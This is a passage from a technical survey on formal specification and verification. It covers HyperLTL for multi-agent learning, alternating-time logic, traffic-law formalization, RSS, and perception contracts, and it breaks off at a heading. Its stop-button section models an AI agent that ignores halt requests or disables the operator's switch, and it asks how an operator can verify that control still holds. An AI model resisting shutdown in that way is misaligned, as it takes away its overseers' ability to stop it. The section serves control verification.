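*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses HyperLTL for reinforcement learning, where each trace represents one agent's path. In its main example, a firefighter and a medic start in a corner of a 3-by-3 grid. The firefighter must reach three burning cells, and the medic must reach two victims, one of them in a burning cell. The formula has the form ∀τ₁ ∃τ₂, where τ₁ is the firefighter's path and τ₂ is the medic's. It requires the two to stay fewer than three cells apart and the medic to stay out of each burning cell until the firefighter has been there, written ¬f_τ₂ U f_τ₁ for cell f.

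The program replaces "there is a path for the medic" with a learned function that chooses the medic's next move based on the firefighter's path so far. It then calculates a robustness value for the joint path, much as STL does for a signal, and uses that value as the reward at each step. A standard learning algorithm uses these rewards to learn the function.

After 5,000 training episodes, the medic needed about 144 steps on average to rescue both victims, compared with 787 for agents trained with a hand-written reward. On a 5-by-5 grid, the medic needed about 8,060 steps, while the comparison agents ran out of time. These results improve on a weak baseline. In the 3-by-3 example, the agents can complete every task in six moves without breaking a rule.

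In another test, two agents had to reach their goals on four maps without colliding. The new method was compared with the same learning algorithm using an ordinary reward, and with agents that had a shield. It took fewer steps than both on three of the maps. On two maps, however, it averaged 0.25 and 0.53 collisions, compared with 0.19 and 0.28 for the ordinary reward. These differences could be chance, since the standard errors are nearly as large as the averages. But the formula forbids every collision, and only the shielded agents had none.

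### What a group can force

In the firefighting formula, "there is a path for the medic" works because the medic is cooperating. An operator who wants to stop an AI agent can't assume the agent will cooperate. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced ATL for such cases. ATL treats the system as a game in which every agent chooses an action at each step and the choices together determine the next state. It replaces CTL's path quantifiers with statements about what groups of agents can achieve (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*). The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F p means that the agents in group A have strategies that eventually make p true, whatever the other agents do.

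Take an operator with a stop button that sends the agent a request to halt.

| | Agent complies | Agent ignores requests |
|---|---|---|
| Operator presses stop | halted | still running |
| Operator waits | still running | still running |

The game repeats until the agent halts. The CTL formula EF halted, which means that the safe outcome is possible, is true because the operator might press stop and the agent might comply. The ATL formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F halted, which means that the operator can force that outcome, is false because an agent that ignores every request keeps running however often the operator presses stop. The formula ⟨⟨operator, agent⟩⟩ F halted is true because the two can halt the system together.

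If a switch that cuts the power replaces the request, both entries in the first row become "halted", and the operator can force the safe outcome alone. But if the agent can also use its turn to disable the switch, the operator can force a halt from the starting state by pressing the switch immediately, but not after the agent has disabled it. The requirement should therefore hold in every reachable state, which is written AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F halted.

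Whoever builds the formal model has to decide what the agent "can" do. If the agent can take any action its tools permit, the formula tests the design of the controls, and a positive result holds for any network someone might install, including one that actively resists. If the model includes the trained network, the agent can do only what that network would do. A system might fail the first check and pass the second because its network never disables the switch, but the second result is much harder to establish.

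Alur and colleagues found that when a model lists every state and combination of actions, the time to check an ATL formula grows only in proportion to the size of the game and the length of the formula. But the game can be huge, since ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state. Alur and colleagues also showed that checking ATL∗, which extends ATL with more complex temporal conditions, requires doubly exponential time.

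### Equilibria and probabilities

In an ATL formula, everyone outside the group may do anything, even things that harm their own interests. Strategy logic, which Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman set out in a 2010 article, can express requirements about agents that pursue goals. It gives strategies names, as HyperLTL does for traces. A pair of strategies x and y is a Nash equilibrium if neither agent could gain by changing its strategy alone:

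(∃x′ goal₁(x′, y) → goal₁(x, y)) ∧ (∃y′ goal₂(x, y′) → goal₂(x, y)).

The first half means that if agent 1 could reach its goal by switching from x to some x′ while agent 2 keeps to y, then agent 1 already reaches its goal with x. Suppose two delivery robots want to get through a narrow doorway. Waiting for each other forever isn't an equilibrium, because either robot could get through by going. If one goes and the other follows, both reach their goals and neither has a reason to change.

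An equilibrium can still be bad for others, for example if the robots block a fire exit while they queue. A designer would therefore want every equilibrium to keep the exit clear, which requires universal quantifiers over both strategies. The computation needed to check strategy logic, like that for HyperLTL, rises steeply with the number of quantifier alternations. *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (2021) combines the two approaches to compare runs that depend on agents' strategies.

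Random choices matter when agents act at the same time. Suppose a guard can watch one of two exits and an intruder picks one to leave by, without either knowing the other's choice. No fixed choice lets the guard force a capture or lets the intruder force an escape, so both ATL formulas are false. A guard who flips a coin catches the intruder half the time whichever exit the intruder picks. PRISM-games, a model checker for games with random events, uses a logic that combines ATL's groups with PCTL's probability limits, so this result becomes

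⟨⟨guard⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [X caught].

Versions of the tool that handle simultaneous moves can also compute equilibria, though the models are small. For example, *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) presents optimal strategies for an aircraft collision-avoidance system over two short horizons, with the time variable starting at 3 and at 4.

### When agents can't see everything

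So far, every agent has known the complete state of the game. Suppose two operators each see half of an agent's activity log, can't talk to each other, and have to press their buttons at the same moment to stop the agent. If each operator remembers everything they have seen (perfect recall), no algorithm can decide in general whether such a group can force an outcome. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves this by translating any Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, into a game. An algorithm for the ATL question could then decide whether any given Turing machine runs forever, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

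The difficulty comes from what the operators don't know about each other. An operator has to act the same way after any two histories he can't tell apart. The first operator may be unable to tell history 1 from history 2, the second unable to tell 2 from 3, and the first unable to tell 3 from 4. Through such a chain, a decision in one history constrains decisions in many others. With perfect recall, the chains can grow without limit as the game goes on, which lets the game represent a Turing machine's unlimited tape.

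Limiting memory can make the problem decidable. If operators respond only to what they see now, there are finitely many strategies to try. But a memoryless operator can't follow a rule such as "stop the agent after the third warning" unless the screen shows the count. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) shows that a fixed limit on memory leaves the problem in the same complexity class as no memory at all. If memory must be finite but has no fixed limit, the problem remains undecidable for three or more players. A limit also weakens a negative answer, since a strategy with more memory might still succeed. A language model's context window is a fixed limit of this kind, but it can hold so many different texts that the limit is of little practical use.

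The other way is to restrict what each agent sees. *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that the problem is decidable for hierarchical observation, in which the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything those below it see. For the two operators, this would mean giving one of them the whole log, which may also be the better way to run the control room.

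### Agents with neural networks

In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues check which outcomes agents can force when a neural network interprets their surroundings and conventional program logic selects their actions. They restrict ATL formulas to a fixed number of steps so they can translate the question into mixed-integer linear programs. Each ReLU unit in the networks needs one yes-or-no variable per step to record whether its input is positive, and linear constraints describe the rest.

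This works only for small networks because the number of variables grows with the number of units and steps. A network with 100 units needs 500 yes-or-no variables for five steps, before the program accounts for what the other agents might do. A network that processes camera images can need millions of variables for each step, because it can have millions of units. A positive answer also covers only the chosen number of steps, so an operator who can keep an agent from disabling the switch for five steps might lose control at the sixth.

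Related work removes some of the other restrictions. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) models the whole agent as a ReLU network in an environment that can respond in several ways. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers networks with memory, and *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) covers groups of any number of agents. A language model that acts through tools is far too large for any of these exact methods.

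For such systems, the formulas are still useful as plans for tests. HyperLTL formulas with only universal quantifiers can be tested on pairs of runs. A tester can change the applicant's name or the user's state of health, run the system again and compare the answers. If the system is deterministic, one pair with different answers proves a violation, but if it samples its answers, the tester has to compare rates. Detecting a rise in refusals from 50% to 51% takes about 40,000 runs with each version of the changed detail, and the test would still miss the rise one time in five.

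Testing an ATL formula requires an opponent. To test whether an operator can stop an agent, a person or a trained model has to play the agent and try to prevent the stop. If the agent cooperates in every test, the successful stops support only the weaker claim EF halted, which means that some possible run reaches a halt.

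## Formalizing traffic rules and safe driving

Most requirements for how a car should drive already exist, whereas someone writing a rule for an email assistant has to invent the requirement. Legislatures have written traffic laws, courts have interpreted them for decades, and researchers can measure how well people follow them. But legislatures wrote these laws for human readers, who fill in gaps from experience. Anyone who turns the laws into formulas has to fill in those gaps explicitly.

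### One rule, from legal text to formula

Section 4(1) of Germany's road traffic regulations requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead that they won't hit it if it suddenly stops, and restricts when they may brake. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) turn these and other motorway rules into formulas, drawing on court decisions, an international convention and advice from lawyers. They first restate each rule in more precise everyday language so that lawyers can check it, then define predicates and write the formula. They use metric temporal logic (MTL), which puts time intervals on its operators as STL does but builds formulas from yes-or-no statements.

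For the automated car, called "ego", and any other vehicle o, the distance rule is

G(same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front(ego, o) ∧ ¬recent_cut_in(o, ego) → safe_distance(ego, o)).

Here recent_cut_in(o, ego) abbreviates a past-time formula that is true if o began to cut in front of the car within the last three seconds. The predicates and their parameters settle most of what the law leaves open:

| Left open in the text | Maierhofer and colleagues' answer |
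|---|---|
| Which vehicle is ahead? | Any vehicle that is at least partly in the same lane and whose rear bumper is beyond the car's front bumper |
| How hard might it brake? | At 10.5 m/s² |
| How does the car respond? | It brakes at 10 m/s² after 0.3 seconds |
| What excuses a short gap? | Another vehicle began to cut in during the last 3 seconds |
| What is abrupt braking? | Slowing by more than 2 m/s², or by 2 m/s² more than a vehicle ahead |
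| What justifies it? | Being too close to the vehicle ahead |

Some of these answers have odd consequences. A vehicle straddling two lanes counts as "ahead" of the cars in both. The braking predicate considers only other vehicles, so it classifies braking hard for a deer on an otherwise empty road as unnecessary.

The printed definition of unnecessary braking also appears to contain an error. It has the form "the car is slowing down → the braking is unjustified". A car that isn't braking satisfies this vacuously, so it would count as braking unnecessarily. Replacing → with ∧ would fix the definition. The software must have used a different version, because about 95% of the recorded vehicles passed the check.

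Formalizing intersection rules takes even more of these decisions. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) defines when a turning car endangers a driver who has priority. The turning car must not make the other driver brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 meters. It must also pass through the area where their paths cross at least a second before the other car or half a second after it. At a yellow light, a car must stop if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². At a stop sign, it must stand still for three seconds within a meter of the line. The rules assume an unobstructed view and leave out pedestrians, cyclists and police officers directing traffic.

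### How often people break the rules

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their motorway rules against drone footage of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways, with each vehicle visible for several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| Speed limits | 77.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| No driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| No impeding the traffic flow | 99.8% |
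| All rules together | 36.6% |

Every vehicle complied with the remaining rules, on stopping, turning around and making room for emergency vehicles, but only because the relevant situations never arose.

The violations in the table add up to 65.3% of vehicles, while 63.4% broke at least one rule. At most 2% can therefore have broken more than one, which means very few vehicles both tailgated and sped. One likely reason is that it's hard to speed while stuck behind another car.

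The distance rule is lenient, even though 37% of drivers broke it within seconds. For two cars both traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), it requires a gap of only about 11 meters. A driver who takes a full second to react would need about 32 meters, even with the same hard braking, so the share of drivers who followed too closely for their own reaction times was higher than 37%.

The stop-sign figure is also misleading in another way. Maierhofer and colleagues found that about 90% of vehicles at two German intersections complied, but most of these counted as compliant only because they never passed a stop sign. If a fifth of all vehicles had passed one, the 10% that broke the rule would be half of those it applied to. Drivers who broke the rule typically rolled slowly past the line or stopped just beyond it. The formula may well be stricter than the law here, since the sign requires drivers to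 stop and give way, and the researchers set the three-second parameter themselves.

### The following distance in RSS

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is based on a legal principle rather than a traffic code. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present it as an interpretation of the duty of care, the tort law principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS requires that a car never cause an accident, but not that it avoid every accident, because a car surrounded by traffic can't prevent others from hitting it. The model formalizes five common-sense rules, the first of which is not to hit someone from behind.

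To find the distance this requires, suppose the front car brakes as hard as anyone may reasonably expect, at B. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond. In the worst case it accelerates at a throughout that time, and then it brakes at a rate of at least b. If the cars' speeds are v_r and v_f, the minimum safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. For a rear car at 30 m/s and a front car at 25 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the terms are:

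| Term | What it measures | b = 4 m/s² | b = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Distance covered at the original speed before braking | 15.0 m | 15.0 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance from accelerating in that time | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) | Rear car's braking distance from 31.5 m/s | 124.0 m | 82.7 m |
| v_f²/(2B) | Front car's braking distance, subtracted | −39.1 m | −39.1 m |
| d | Minimum safe gap | 100.3 m | 59.0 m |

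The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is enough to rule out an earlier collision because the front car brakes harder than the rear car. After their speeds match, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes, braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the analysis in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proves that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

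The proof doesn't determine the parameters, which strongly affect the required gap. For the same two speeds, the parameters in the German motorway rules give a gap of about 24 meters instead of the 100 meters above, mainly because they assume the rear car can brake at 10 m/s². If a wet road limited the rear car's braking to 5 m/s², it would need about 69 meters.

Larger gaps also reduce how many cars a road can carry. If every car is 5 meters long and travels at 30 m/s, RSS allows about 1,200 cars per lane per hour with b = 4 and 2,300 with b = 6. Other drivers are likely to cut into a 100-meter gap, and the automated car would have to drop back each time. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would require a gap of 139 meters. With a smaller gap, the guarantee doesn't cover a front car that stops almost instantly because it hits a stalled truck.

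Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the parameters, possibly with different values for robotic cars, human drivers and icy roads. IEEE 2846 is the engineering standard for such assumptions about other road users. Choosing b is a policy decision because it involves trading collision risk against traffic flow.

### When rules conflict

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road too close for the car to stop. The oncoming lane is empty, but the car would have to cross a solid line to reach it. If the specification joins the formulas for "don't hit people" and "don't cross a solid line" with "and", every available path violates it, so it provides no basis for choosing to cross the line rather than hit the pedestrian.

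Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, deal with this by ranking the rules. They worked at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that assigns every possible outcome a number of zero or more, measuring how badly the outcome violates the rule. An outcome x is at least as good as an outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. With protection of people ranked above lane markings, crossing the line is better than hitting the pedestrian. (Censi and colleagues' own example has an obstacle in place of the pedestrian.)

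Measuring the degree of violation also gives the car guidance when it can't avoid breaking a rule. A yes-or-no speed rule, for example, gives a car that has already exceeded the limit no reason to slow down. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how far the car exceeded the limit and for how long. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still brakes when it can't avoid a collision.

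The order of the rules can greatly change a car's behavior. In one experiment, the planner of a car traveling at 9.5 m/s was given false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 meters ahead, one in each lane, so that a collision seemed unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake and the impact would be slower. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, even though this meant a faster impact.

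Under strict ranking, a lower-ranked rule can also never outweigh a higher-ranked one. If keeping clear of parked cars ranks above staying in the lane, a car with less than the required clearance would cross the line to gain one more centimeter. Engineers can instead give two rules the same rank and combine them with weights, but then they have to choose the weights.

Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and estimate that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, too many to rank one by one, so the plan was to sort the rules into about a dozen groups, which form 66 pairs. A rulebook can also leave some pairs unranked, which makes it a partial specification. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, not engineers,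 should set the rankings that involve safety and liability, after public debate. Earlier work on overtaking rules in Queensland also used priorities to resolve conflicts between rules, according to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021).

### Language models and onboard monitors

Formalizing laws by hand is slow. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive formalized set of traffic rules in the literature. Researchers have since tried to speed up the work with language models.

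*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to translate 20 rules from German court decisions about solid white lines into Prolog, a logic programming language. The prompt has the model identify who may or may not do what and describe the traffic scene before writing code. With this prompt, the model translated 15 rules correctly, compared with 12 using an older prompt with 19 worked examples. It got four rules right only with the new prompt and one only with the older prompt, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

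The remaining problems are mostly the ones that Maierhofer and colleagues had to settle by hand. Given a phrase such as "safe distance", the model tended to write a predicate called safe_distance without defining the distance in meters, so the code matched the text but a car couldn't run it. The model also didn't consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. Because Prolog has no temporal operators, "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a prohibition that never ends.

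A car also has to know which laws apply where it is. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and trained a small language model to match each one to the road situations it covers. Without training, the model found 96% of the correct matches, but only one in five of the matches it proposed was correct. With training, it found 95%, and 76% of its proposed matches were correct. The trained model's F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.80, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative. The model then derived requirements for each situation, which were scored on how many words they shared with an expert's version. They scored 0.73 for things a car must do and 0.77 for things it must not do, but a requirement with "left" in place of "right" could still score well.

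Jian and colleagues also installed a compliance monitor in 20 automated cars at a national competition in China, where the cars drove on real roads among simulated vehicles and pedestrians. Seventeen made illegal maneuvers across lane markings, and more than half failed to yield to traffic with priority, such as emergency vehicles or pedestrians at crosswalks. Experts confirmed the monitor's results. These figures don't measure how often commercial robotaxis break the law, because the entries came from research institutions and the organizers designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations. Jian and colleagues cite individual press reports about commercial cars, including one of a Waymo taxi that allegedly blocked emergency crews, but such reports can't establish a rate.

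*ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts violations of laws with time limits, such as a requirement to move off soon after a light turns green. A small automaton starts a countdown when the light changes, resets if the car moves, and enters a violation state if the time runs out. While there is still time to act, the monitor can estimate the probability that the automaton will reach that state.

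### Courtesy and liability

Many people would object that good driving depends on things no traffic code contains. Drivers wave each other through, edge over a solid line to pass a broken-down van, and let someone merge who has no right to. A car that strictly followed the formulas might wait behind the van indefinitely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly agree. They warn that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic, and one of their five rules is that "right-of-way is given, not taken". *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which formalizes RSS in a logic of obligation and permission, calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

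The human compliance data support this objection less than they might seem to. Rolling past a stop line when nobody is coming may be a sensible exception, but following too closely at 108 km/h does not help other road users.

The main reply concerns liability. After a crash, a human driver can explain why he crossed a solid line, and a court can decide whether the reason was good enough. A manufacturer decides in advance, for every car it sells, which reasons are good enough. If its cars cross solid lines to pass broken-down vans, they do so because of a rule, a threshold or the weights of a network in their software. If the rule is stated, regulators can object before a crash and courts can judge the decision afterwards. Maierhofer and colleagues add that legislators kept traffic rules vague partly because courts often lack evidence, whereas automated cars record what happens around them.

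This reply is convincing for exceptions that put someone at risk, such as crossing into the oncoming lane, and a rulebook can state them as priorities. It is weaker for ordinary courtesy, which nobody could list in full and which rarely leads to a lawsuit. A partial specification is better for courtesy. Formulas can set the minimum gaps and the right of way, and a learned planner can decide within those limits when to let someone in. Censi and colleagues similarly suggest learning preferences such as clearance from local driving data while keeping the higher-priority safety rules fixed.

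A court won't necessarily accept a stated rule. Maierhofer and colleagues point out that RSS has no legal basis because it doesn't derive from any national law. A manufacturer could therefore lose in court even if its car kept exactly the RSS distance.

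## Specifying perception and using learned models as specifications

The traffic formulas refer to "any other vehicle o", which assumes that software has already turned camera images into a list of vehicles. That software is usually a trained network, and it needs a requirement of its own, such as "report every pedestrian". As a formula over images x, this is

∀x (Pedestrian(x) → Report(x)).

Report(x) is easy to check because it refers to the network's output, but nobody knows how to write Pedestrian(x), which must be true of exactly the pixel arrays that show a pedestrian.

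A specification is usually simpler than the program it describes. A specification for sorting, for example, only has to require that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input. Perception lacks such a simple specification. A formula that correctly determined whether any image contained a pedestrian would itself be a pedestrian detector, and engineers could run it instead of the network. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) point out in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that engineers use machine learning for vision because they can't specify the task clearly. A correct formula over pixels may not even exist, since a person and a life-size photograph of a person can produce the same image.

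### Wrong labels and real disagreement

Labeled images take the place of the missing definition, but some labels are wrong, for example because an annotator overlooked a pedestrian in the shade. Such cases have a right answer, and more annotators will usually find it. If each of five annotators independently overlooks the pedestrian 10% of the time, the majority does so less than 1% of the time.

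Adding annotators doesn't help when people disagree about what "pedestrian" means. Some will count a child in a stroller or a man stepping off a bicycle, and others won't, however carefully they look. A majority vote produces a label but hides the fact that nobody decided what the word covers. Someone has to set a convention, such as that anyone outside a vehicle counts.

Neither remedy provides a formula for Pedestrian(x). Nobody could write one even if everyone agreed on whether each image showed a pedestrian, so researchers have looked for requirements that don't need one.

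### Robustness and consistency

Small-perturbation robustness requires a network to give nearly identical images the same result. It can be specified without defining a pedestrian, but it doesn't require the result to be correct, so a network that reports "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. Seshia shows a street sign that a network labels a birdhouse after a small change to the image, and asks whether such a change could occur in practice and how it would affect the system containing the network. He also asks about large pixel changes that leave the scene equivalent, which this kind of robustness doesn't cover.

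Other requirements concern whether detections are consistent over time. Dokhanchi, Fainekos and colleagues introduced timed quality temporal logic in 2018 to express them. A formula can pick out an object in one frame and refer to its class and confidence in later frames. For example, it can require that an object detected as a cyclist with confidence above 0.7 still be detected as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, in each of the next five frames. In 2022, Hekmatnejad, Fainekos and colleagues presented spatio-temporal perception logic, which adds operations on image regions. With these, a formula can require an object's bounding boxes in consecutive frames to overlap.

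These formulas don't need labels, so engineers can check them on any recorded drive. They detect flickering, which is a sign of error because cyclists don't vanish for a tenth of a second. But a detector that mistakes a cyclist for a mailbox in every frame satisfies them, and one that never reports a cyclist satisfies them vacuously. A correct detector can also violate them when a cyclist passes behind a truck.

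### Using people as the standard

Hu and colleagues propose that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's ability to recognize what it shows, it shouldn't affect the network's either. They measure the visible change with a number Δ, which is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image, and otherwise 1 minus a standard image-quality score.

To find out how much change people tolerate, they showed images to about 2,000 people for 0.2 seconds each and asked whether each image contained a car. Some images were originals, and others had one of eight changes, such as frost, blur or noise. With frost, people's accuracy held up to Δ = 0.84. The requirement for a network is then

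m(frosted images with Δ ≤ 0.84) ≥ m(original images),

where m is the network's accuracy. A second version needs no labels because it compares the network's answers before and after the change.

Hu and colleagues report that ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, satisfies neither version for Gaussian noise. The evidence is weak. The network's accuracy was 0.45 percentage points lower on noisy images, with a standard error of 0.61 points, so the true drop could easily be zero. The test counts the requirement as met only if the data show with 95% confidence that accuracy doesn't drop. A network that is exactly as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones would fail this test 95% of the time. It is reasonable to require evidence that a network meets the requirement, but the test should then allow a small drop.

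The requirement is also relative to the network's own performance. In one of Hu and colleagues' illustrations, ResNet50 satisfies the accuracy requirement because it classifies only a third of the images correctly both before and after changes in brightness. The limits apply only to images similar to those tested. For frost, the limit falls from 0.84 to 0.61 on a set of much smaller pictures. Because the tests use single still images, they leave out anything that depends on time. A human standard also sets no requirement for conditions where people see badly, such as on an unlit road, although a car with radar could do better there.

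### Perception contracts

A controller can often tolerate perception errors that stay within known bounds. A perception contract states those bounds. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which deals with camera-based automatic landing, relates such contracts to the assume-guarantee reasoning behind contracts between components.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) give the definition in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. Let R be a set of safe states in which the controller could keep the car if perception were perfect. A contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates, and it must meet two conditions:

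- **Conformance:** for every state x in R and every environment the contract covers, the network's estimate is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** for every state x in R, the controller's response to any estimate in M(x) keeps the car in R.

Suppose a car needs 50 meters to stop, and the contract permits distance estimates within 10% of the truth. A controller that brakes when the estimate falls to 50 meters doesn't meet the correctness condition, because the true distance might be only about 45 meters. Braking at an estimate of 55 meters is early enough, since the true distance is then at least 55/1.1 = 50 meters. Engineers can prove this without examining the network, but they have to test whether its estimates stay within 10% in rain and fog.

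On the road, the car has only the estimated distance, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. An estimate of 55 meters means the true distance is between 50 and about 61 meters, and the controller acts on the riskiest value, 50. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) describes a related method that computes a set containing the true value with high probability. A quadcopter using this method landed safely on a pad where a baseline controller failed.

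Miao and colleagues tested their method on simulated cruise control and lane keeping, using every combination of three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With the true state from the simulator, all 54 runs were safe. With estimates from the perception networks, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. They then trained another network on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states to produce the set of possible true states. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe and increased driving time by only 2.8% on average.

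In the other 12 runs, the true state was sometimes outside the learned set, so the conformance condition failed and the safety theorem didn't apply. This may not fully explain the failures, because one controller was safe in all 15 of its bad-weather runs and another in only 6, on the same tracks and in the same weather. Miao and colleagues describe checking the logs of the failed runs but not the successful ones. On separate test data, the learned set missed the true state 8.8% of the time, so the successful runs probably contained misses too, and some controllers may tolerate them better.

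A perception contract limits the error in a quantity such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, but it doesn't define what counts as a vehicle. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, it outputs no distance, so a limit on distance error doesn't cover the failure. The contract has to treat "nothing there" as an estimate and rule it out whenever a pedestrian is present. Testing that condition requires a person or a simulator to identify the pedestrians.

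### Specifying only the whole system

Another approach is to set a requirement on the whole system and none on perception itself. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that searches simulations for violations of such a requirement. In one test, a car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 meters. The requirement, written as a formula, was that the car keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot while changing lanes.

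The search program varied the positions of all the objects, the color of the broken-down vehicle, and the automated car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The car then changed lanes too late and crashed into the vehicle. The program found this failure without anyone having to define a traffic cone or suspect that orange vehicles would be a problem.

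This method also separates dangerous errors from harmless ones. Seshia describes two images that a network in an emergency braking system misclassified. Only one of these errors was a real hazard.

However, the result applies only to the system the engineers tested. A network that overlooks cones in front of orange vehicles might be harmless in a car with radar but dangerous in one without it. A supplier that sells only the network also needs something to test it against. Seshia and colleagues suggest that an inexact "likely specification", inferred from examples of the component's behavior, could be enough for this.

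### Putting a trained model inside the formula

A simulator provides the true positions of all the cones, but a monitor on a real car doesn't have them. It can instead use a learned predicate, whose truth depends on a trained model's output, such as whether a score exceeds a threshold. Learned predicates also work for properties whose true value no simulator could provide. For example, G ¬toxic requires that a classifier never label an assistant's reply toxic, and F done requires that a model eventually classify the user's task as complete.

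Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use trained networks in formulas for verification. The requirement that a car stop at stop signs becomes

∀x (g(x) = stop sign → f(x) = brake),

where f is the network that controls the car and g is a separate network that recognizes signs. A verifier looks for an image that g classifies as a stop sign but for which f doesn't brake. Existing tools for verifying neural networks can do this by treating the two networks as one larger one.

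A proof of this formula is only as good as g. If g doesn't recognize a stop sign covered in stickers, the formula allows f to drive past it. The opposite error can produce useless counterexamples. Because x ranges over all possible images, the verifier may return noise that g classifies as a stop sign.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng et al., 2023) derives the predicate from the network being verified. For any input, each ReLU unit in a network is either active or inactive. The researchers record which units are almost always active, and which almost always inactive, for training images of one class. This neural activation pattern serves as the predicate, and a verifier tries to prove that the network never misclassifies an input that fits the pattern. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they verified large regions of the input space with patterns that still covered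 84% of the data.

These regions are much larger than the neighborhoods around single images that robustness proofs usually cover. But the pattern can't reveal a mistake the network makes consistently. If the network treats mannequins as pedestrians, images of mannequins can fit the pedestrian pattern too.

### How errors add up

A learned predicate with a low error rate can still make a formula unreliable over a long run. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies toxic. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 harmless replies is

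1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The monitor would therefore report a violation of G ¬toxic in 63% of clean conversations of this length. If one conversation in 100 contains a toxic reply, fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations are toxic, even if the classifier catches every toxic reply. To flag only 1% of clean conversations, the classifier would need an error rate of about 0.01% per reply.

The effect of a perception error depends on the temporal operator. One false alarm is enough to violate an "always" specification, and one false positive is enough to satisfy an "eventually" specification. If a model wrongly judges an unfinished task complete 1% of the time, F done ("eventually done") accepts 63% of 100-step runs in which the agent never finishes.

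Errors usually aren't independent. If all the classifier's mistakes occur in conversations about medicine, it might get every reply wrong in 1% of clean conversations and make no mistakes in the rest. If it instead makes exactly one mistake in each conversation, it flags all of them. The error rate per reply is 1% in both cases, so engineers have to measure the error rate on whole runs.

One remedy is to report a violation only after two flags in a row. If errors are independent, this would reduce false alarms to about 1% of clean conversations. It helps much less when errors cluster, and it would miss an isolated toxic reply.

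### What optimization does to a learned specification

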